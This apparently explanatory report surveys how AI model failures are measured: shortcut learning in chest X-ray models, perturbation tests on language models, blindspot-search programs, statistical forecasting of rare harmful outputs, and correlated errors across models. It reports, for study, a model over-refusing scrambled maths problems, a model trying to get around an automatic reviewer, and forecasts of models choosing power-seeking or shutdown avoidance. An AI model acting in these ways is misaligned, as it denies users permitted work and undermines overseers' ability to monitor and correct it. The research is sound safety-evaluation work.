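Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger language models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable on rare words than on common ones, so copies trained from different seeds may still differ on unusual text.

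### Shortcut learning

Underspecification gives copies of a model different faults, but the training data can also give them all the same fault. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous.

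In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

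A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. In almost three-quarters of those pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH, so a model could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

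A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right helped reveal the hospital, but most other parts of the image were also enough. The network could also tell Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department with 100% accuracy, because they used portable scanners from different manufacturers. The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images afterwards.

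To test whether pneumonia models used this information as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC on the two hospitals' held-out images to 0.899 but lowered it on Indiana's to 0.641.

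The exact size of the loss is uncertain because only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia. The hospitals' labels also followed different standards, which could explain some of the drop in the original comparison. In two of the five comparisons between hospitals, the models did about as well on the new hospital's images as on images from the hospitals they were trained on.

### Hidden subgroups

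Some shortcuts work at every hospital and still put patients at risk. A patient with a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, usually gets a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on the NIH images and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain.

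The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain, and 0.77 for cases without one. Untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the model was worst at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Testing at a second hospital might not have revealed the problem, because doctors there use chest drains too.

The team called the problem *hidden stratification*. It occurs when a single label covers several subgroups that nobody has labelled separately, and the larger ones dominate the average score. They also found it in a hip fracture model, which detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. Poor performance on a subgroup is not always dangerous. A model tested on limb X-rays did worst on degenerative joint disease, which is rarely urgent.

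A radiologist found the drain problem by reviewing the model's errors and noticing that many missed cases had no drain. Someone working this way can easily overlook a rare subgroup. Hospital records don't always help find these subgroups either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that failures often don't match the information developers have about each image.

### Altered problems for current language models

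A comparable stress test for language models changes the form of a problem without making it harder. If accuracy falls, the model must have depended on something in the original wording or layout. Earlier models were often very sensitive to these changes. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites research in which small changes in phrasing lowered accuracy by as much as 42.1% or raised it by as much as 35.3%. Reordering the answers in a multiple-choice test moved some models by as many as eight places in a ranking.

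Stronger models now handle rewording much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) turned 100 school maths problems into 4,473 altered versions and tested four models on them. All four became less accurate overall, but the stronger ones did well on changes that preserved the meaning. The amount of alteration that made a model collapse depended on the type of change, so no single robustness score would describe a model.

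Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much stranger changes to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Their 13 alterations, all of which a person with pen and paper could undo, included reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems together and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. When a problem needed decoding, they explained the rule in the prompt.

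| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open weights) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus (Anthropic) | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Nemotron-7B (open weights) | 53% |

Claude mostly declined to answer instead of answering wrongly. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get past its safeguards. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but only 65% when the same text ran up and down in columns. Scores on the ordinary problems would not have revealed these differences among the three leading models.

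Few users will type a question in a zigzag. The test also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit, so a low score doesn't always mean faulty reasoning. In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, the team put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All the open-weight models they tested became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the leading commercial models lost less accuracy.

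Familiar problems with a small but important change can be harder for models than scrambled ones. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed the conditions of well-known riddles and logic puzzles, often so that the answer became trivial. The best of 11 models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they gave the solution to the original puzzle. Recognising the puzzle is a shortcut that fails when the conditions change. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but didn't close the gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment didn't measure how often the newest ones make this mistake.

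A drop in accuracy can also come from a flaw in the test. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models' accuracy collapsed as Tower of Hanoi puzzles got larger. Lawsen replied that parts of the experiment's design may have lowered the scores unfairly.

### Automated searches for weak subgroups

Since nobody can list every subgroup in advance, researchers have built programs to find those where a model performs poorly. Most convert each image to a list of numbers, group similar images and report the groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, which worked well on the pneumothorax images. It separated a group with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, from a group with few errors, in which 84% did. On the limb X-rays, it failed to separate the subgroups they already knew about.

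In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured how often such programs succeed. They planted faults in models by mislabeling certain groups of training images, then ran four search programs, including their own, PlaneSpot. They knew every fault for simple computer-drawn pictures of shapes, so there they could also count false alarms, meaning reported groups that didn't match any real fault.

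| Search program | Planted faults found in drawn shapes | False alarms among reported groups in drawn shapes | Planted faults found in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The best program missed about half of the planted faults in photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues had relaxed the standard for counting a fault as found. The programs generally did worse when a model had several faults or when a fault affected a narrower group, such as elephants with people rather than all zebras. Faults that arise naturally may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. The team couldn't count false alarms in the photographs, because the models probably had natural faults that nobody knew about.

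A later experiment by some of the same researchers did measure false alarms for natural faults. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where the model was failing. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

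Descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time. Those based on groups from PlaneSpot, the program that had found the most planted faults, were correct 49% of the time. Students who saw a random selection of the model's errors were right 35% of the time, and PlaneSpot's advantage over that was small enough to be due to chance.

The programs look for errors, which can mislead people. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a program collects the other 10% and reports them as a group, a developer may conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. A group that is easy to describe isn't more likely to be a real weakness, either. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two programs overall. The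 three students who saw each group all described it the same way for only a quarter of the groups.

A developer who acts on a false alarm may waste money collecting data or make the model worse on other groups, so it is essential to check each description on new images, as Johnson and colleagues did. Statistical corrections can also help, because a search through many small groups will find some that look bad by chance. With a 5% threshold, for example, searching 1,000 harmless groups would raise about 50 false alarms. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compared several such corrections.

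Newer programs start from possible explanations instead of groups of images. *GH-ESD*, a 2025 paper from Apple by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, used a language model to suggest conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A second model, which handles both images and text, scored how well each image fitted the condition, and the program kept the conditions for which errors were more common in better-fitting images. In a test on object detection, 73% of the program's ten top-ranked results were correct, compared with 63% for the earlier methods. But the test covered only types of failure that experts had already defined, and the test's designers had replaced all other errors with correct answers, so it couldn't measure whether the program finds failures that nobody has thought of.

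The same limit applies to Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), who looked for groups of errors in classifying toxic comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. For several groups that people had already defined, they needed only 2–10% of the available labels for competitive accuracy. That could save a lot of labeling work once a developer suspects a weakness.

Some medical failures may be especially hard to find this way. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to discard variation that is irrelevant to the task, such as differences in how the image was taken. These differences may be missing from the network's internal representation even when they cause errors, so a search program that uses that representation may not find those errors. Model A's failure on portable X-rays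 could be of this type.

### Why stress tests don't give a failure rate in use

A stress test measures how often a model fails in one situation. As with Model A's portable X-rays, the effect on the overall failure rate also depends on how common that situation is, which has to be measured from records of actual use. In the hip fracture test, the model missed 10% of subtle fractures. These made up about 6% of all fractures, so they added about 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate. At a clinic where 30% of fractures were subtle, they would add 3 points.

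Researchers also choose tests they expect to be hard, so published failures aren't a random sample of what happens in use. D'Amour and colleagues, for instance, reported results for pixelated and otherwise damaged photographs at the highest available level of damage. Most experiments leave out the people who might catch an error. A doctor diagnosing pneumonia also considers the patient's symptoms and history, which Zech and colleagues' models didn't have. Studies of clinical tools in use can measure some of these effects, and researchers have tried using statistics to forecast very rare harmful outputs.

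Measuring how common a situation is can take a lot of work. Mount Sinai had recorded whether the scanner was portable for 39,574 of its 42,396 X-rays, so portable images were easy to count. But the pneumothorax images had no labels for chest drains, so a radiologist had to go through the test set and add them. That count would still not apply to an emergency department, where most patients with a new pneumothorax have not yet had a drain. There, the subgroup the model handles poorly could be most of the cases instead of a fifth.

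## Experiments that forecast failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that happens once in a million uses probably won't occur during a stress test, yet developers mostly rely on counting the failures they see in tests. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples. In their own main example, 2,000 runs of a model usually produced no failures, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

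### The chance that one query produces a failure

Even when a test finds no failures, researchers can learn more from it because language models answer partly at random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software usually draws one according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once.

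Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows a given behaviour. A single answer is only a pass or a fail. The elicitation probability is a number between 0 and 1 even for queries that pass, so it shows which of them came close to failing. It also gives the risk of a whole deployment. The formula for the chance of at least one failure is the same as before, except that each of the *n* queries now has its own probability, from *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

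1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a large deployment will contain worse queries than a small test. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast how much worse those queries will be. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

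They first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of values above a high level falls in a nearly straight line as the level goes up. If *Q* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, that share is 1/*n*, so

ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries exceed a higher score. Since ln(1/*n*) is −ln *n*, solving for *Q* gives

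*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper prints this last formula with the sign of *b* reversed, apparently by mistake.) Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore adds a constant amount to *Q* and multiplies −ln *p* by a constant factor less than 1.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. Then −ln *p* has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast is that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

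| Queries | −ln *p* | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 0.02 |

A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 queries would learn that a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one that fails one time in 50.

### How accurate the forecasts were

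Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on two Claude models from 2024, both before and after post-training. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries asking for harmful information. They then used the token probabilities to compute how likely each query was to produce one particular harmful sentence, without having to sample any answers. They divided the queries into small "test" sets and large "deployment" sets, made a forecast from each test set and compared it with the highest probability in the deployment set.

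Of the forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 deployment queries, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these last two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

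The team also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

A single fixed sentence is a crude measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the team drew real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 for each query, and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the probabilities were much higher and left less room for error. The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and forecast how often it would choose to gain power or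 avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst instructions was five percentage points. They caution that a model's choices in such questions may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

### When deployment queries come from somewhere else

The method assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same source. This was true in the experiments, because the same model wrote both. In real use, attackers switch approaches when one fails, and customers find uses that the developer never tested. For example, a forecast for the X-ray reader Model A based only on images from fixed machines would have missed its failure on images from portable ones.

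Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or from a trial with real users, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive after release. That would reduce the mismatch, but past queries can't represent uses that haven't begun yet.

Developers also have to choose which behaviour to forecast, so the method couldn't have predicted the failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which involved a behaviour that no test measured.

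The experiments tested forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because generating more queries was too expensive. Popular chatbots receive billions of queries a day, so a developer who starts with 1,000 test queries has to forecast for a deployment about a million times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far, but they haven't checked. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make a model's worst cases easier to forecast by fine-tuning it until extreme-value forecasts of its highest risk scores become accurate.

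### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling real answers because of the cost. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small open-weight models. Developers had trained these models to refuse such requests, and none of the requests used a jailbreak. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

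| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always takes the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmless answers 74% of the time. For many requests, it answered harmfully only a few times in thousands of attempts. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these rare failures and rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe.

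The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. It flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests with Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate was probably lower than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the judge can't recognise.

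### Importance sampling

Drawing more than three million answers from each model is practical only when the models are small. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer. Researchers draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration. Let *p*(*x*) be the original model's probability of giving an answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the altered model's. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. From *k* answers drawn from the altered model, the estimate for the original is

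(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all *k* answers

Suppose a query has only one possible harmful answer, which the original model gives with a probability of 0.00002 and the altered model with a probability of 0.2. In 500 draws, the altered model gives that answer about 100 times. Each is weighted by 0.00002/0.2, or 0.0001, so together they add up to 0.01. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00002, the original model's probability. With 500 draws from the original model, the researchers would have only a 1% chance of seeing the harmful answer.

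The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can give every harmful answer that the original can. But if the altered model gives some of those answers much less often than the original does, they will usually be missing from the sample, and the estimate will be too low with no obvious sign of error. If one does turn up, its ratio *p*/*q* is so large that the estimate may be far too high. Angell and colleagues therefore chose altered models that stayed close to the original, and used the original to finish some of the answers. Their estimates matched those from direct counting but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

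This efficiency let them test how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, as ordinary users might, without trying to trick the model. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Direct counting can't confirm a figure as low as one in a million from 10,000 samples, but it did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A developer who tests only one wording of a request could therefore get a very misleading result, even with thousands of samples.

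Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy version of the forecasting problem because the "deployment" set was only a little more than twice the size of the test set, and nearly every request had wordings in both.

### Newer methods for rarer failures

Angell and colleagues needed examples of the behaviour to build and tune their altered models, but a developer may have no examples of the rarest failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model with a signal that is available before any failure has occurred. For instance, if the event is a certain word appearing in the text, the signal is the probability of that word at each step. A penalty keeps the altered model from differing too much from the original.

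Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety fine-tuning made to a model and continue past the original model until failures are common enough to count. They then estimate the failure rate of the model in use by assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly with distance. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 samples failed at 5.5 steps from the model in use, where one step is the size of the original fine-tuning change. If each step back reduced the rate to a quarter (an invented figure), the model in use would fail about once in 17,000 runs. They get the actual slope from the same samples by averaging how fast the probability of each failing answer changes with distance.

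Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study random inputs instead of random answers. They search a model's possible internal states in stages to estimate how often an input makes the model choose a given next token. If one state in ten passes each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, regularly check unfinished answers and spend more of their samples on continuing those that seem more likely to end in failure. This method doesn't need an altered model.

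| Method | Models | Events with known probabilities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu (July) | Three, with one to four layers | A given next token, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Better or worse than an older method, depending on the scoring |
| Yang and colleagues (September) | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | 319 events involving given words or profanity, down to 1 in a billion | For the rarest GPT-2 word events, 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 15, from 128 samples each |
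| Reichherzer and colleagues (October) | Qwen3-8B | 41 rates of insecure code, down to a few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three, from batches of 1,024 judged samples |

For word events rarer than one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues' method used less than one 800th of the computing that direct sampling would need, including the computing used to train the altered model. That training is wasted on common events. Their method needed about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling to estimate how often three ordinary words appeared in a certain order, which happened in 0.26% of texts. Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly modifies whole texts to move them towards the event. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

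Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling can be badly wrong when the altered model doesn't fail in the same ways as the real one. In tests that asked for a single line of code, which could be insecure in only one form, importance sampling was the most accurate method, although it needed three to four times as many judged samples when the researchers used some of them to choose the altered model. Other tests asked for a whole function, which could be insecure in several forms. In one of these, the altered model produced none of the insecure programs that the real model had written, and importance sampling gave a rate more than 60 times too low. The straight-line method was only 31% too high in that test, but another of its estimates was five times too high and a third was eight times too low. The researchers could tell which forms were missing only because they had already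 counted the real model's failures directly, which a developer who needed an estimate would not have done.

Checking the methods on realistic failures is difficult for the same reason. To measure a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10%, researchers would need around 100 billion ordinary samples. Yang and colleagues chose words as their events because they could calculate each word's true probability from the model's next-token probabilities, without waiting for the word to appear. Researchers can't do the same for an agent deleting a customer's database. Reichherzer and colleagues tested more realistic failures, but only those common enough to occur at least five times in direct sampling.

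### How to score an estimate of a rare failure

Even when the true probabilities are known, the choice of error score can decide which method looks best. Under squared relative error, a common score, an estimate of zero scores 1 and an estimate 100 times too high scores 9,801. A few large overestimates can therefore dominate the average, and a short trial may not contain any of them. Yang and colleagues instead measure errors in orders of magnitude and report the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

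Parulekar and Liu let the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. If *μ* is the true probability and *m* the estimate, the penalty before weighting for rarity is

∫ (*u* − *μ*)/(*u* + *ε*)ᵅ d*u*, taken from *u* = *μ* to *u* = *m*

The small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and *α* sets the balance between penalties for low and high estimates. When *α* is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. When *α* is 2, the low estimate's penalty is nearly five times the high one's.

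With the balanced setting, Parulekar and Liu's method did better than the best older one on two of their three models and tied on the third. With *α* at 2, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the older method, but one with too many alarms to investigate might not.

The reference values have errors too. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, Parulekar and Liu relied on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

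## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

Every copy of a model has the same faults, so one precaution is to use more than one model. Someone wrongly rejected by one company's system can try another company, and a developer can have one model check another's answers. Both depend on the models failing on different inputs. Researchers have found that language models from different companies often fail on the same inputs, and even give the same wrong answer. Faults in the tests explain only some of this agreement.

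### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share components. The usual worry is that they will fail together when something unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also make ordinary decisions worse, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

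In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own reviewer or an algorithm that both can use. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

Suppose two firms are choosing among three applicants, one excellent and two equally ordinary. Each firm's reviewer ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%, independently of the other firm's reviewer. An algorithm does better, at 65%, 20% and 15%, but gives both firms the same ranking.

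If both firms use reviewers, the one that hires first hires the excellent applicant 60% of the time. Otherwise it hires an ordinary applicant, and the other firm hires the excellent one if its reviewer ranked that person first (60%) or second behind the applicant already hired (10%). The chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list, and the excellent applicant is among them only 85% of the time.

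Each firm still has a reason to switch, as its own chance of getting the excellent applicant shows:

| | Other firm uses its reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its reviewer | 44.00% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.50% | 42.50% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. So both firms adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. They lose the second reviewer's separate assessment, which sometimes picked out an applicant the first had underrated.

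Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms can fall into this trap however accurate their reviewers are, if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better on average than the second person on that list. The second is that a firm that hires after its competitor does better when the competitor uses a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in another, sharing an algorithm has no effect. The losses in their examples were small. In one, the total quality of the hires fell by about 4%, and in another, each firm's average hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the reviewers, sharing it is better for everyone.

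The 2021 paper left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the best possible total quality is at most twice what firms get by each pursuing its own interest. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who worked on the 2021 paper.) The proof requires every source of advice to be more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. A biased algorithm might not meet that requirement, and then the loss can be much larger.

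### How often language models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether firms that buy different models avoid making the same mistakes. The study used the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

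| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The figures expected by chance differ because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options and the HELM questions had four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

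More accurate pairs of models agreed more often, even when the two models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives to each option.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 résumé-job pairs themselves and calculated each model's error as its rating minus theirs. The models' errors were again strongly correlated, and more so for the more accurate models. But because each pair's human rating was used for every model, a mistake in that rating would have shifted all the models' errors together.

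Random guessing is also a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are tempting and models may favour certain positions, such as option C. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for each model's preference for certain positions by shuffling its wrong answers among the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on wrong answers more often than the shuffled data would predict. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance, since it and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on only 12 questions. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of tempting answers, but that effect matters in use too, because a question that misleads every model is a shared failure.

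### How much of the agreement comes from bad answer keys

A faulty answer key can make models seem to share errors, because two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues asked 14 experts to check 5,700 questions from MMLU, the question set used on HELM, and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions were faulty. Some had the wrong answer in the key, while others were unclear or had several right answers or none.

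In virology, 57 of the 100 questions checked were faulty. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all 100 questions but 93% on the sound ones. About 40 of its 43 apparent errors were therefore on faulty questions.

These figures give a rough limit on how much faulty questions could matter. Suppose the test marks two models wrong together on 20% of questions, and every faulty question leads both to the same "wrong" answer. Faulty questions then make up about a third of their joint errors, and the models would give the same answer in 55% of joint errors even if they picked wrong answers at random on the rest. For a better pair, marked wrong together on only 10% of questions, the rate would be 77%. Faulty questions could therefore in principle explain most of the gap between 33% and 60% on HELM. They could also explain why accurate pairs agree more, because better models make fewer real errors but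 are still marked wrong on the faulty questions.

The real effect is probably much smaller, since two models won't necessarily give the same answer to an unclear question. Repeating the count with only the sound questions would give a better estimate. The problem also affects other benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had inherited errors from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

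Better evidence comes from tests that depend less on the answer key. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. 100 people had already answered each question, and even when at least 80 of them agreed, the models' errors were far from independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 18 models 63 hard programming problems and checked their answers by running the code. All 18 failed on five problems, although with so few problems tested, the true share of such problems could be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

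In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) showed how to prove that models share errors without using an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The method gives only a minimum because it misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

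### Why separately built models share faults

Different models may make the same mistakes because they share components. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. They measured it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people, all three should fail the same 0.1% of people if the failures are independent. If all three actually fail the same 1%, the ratio is 10.

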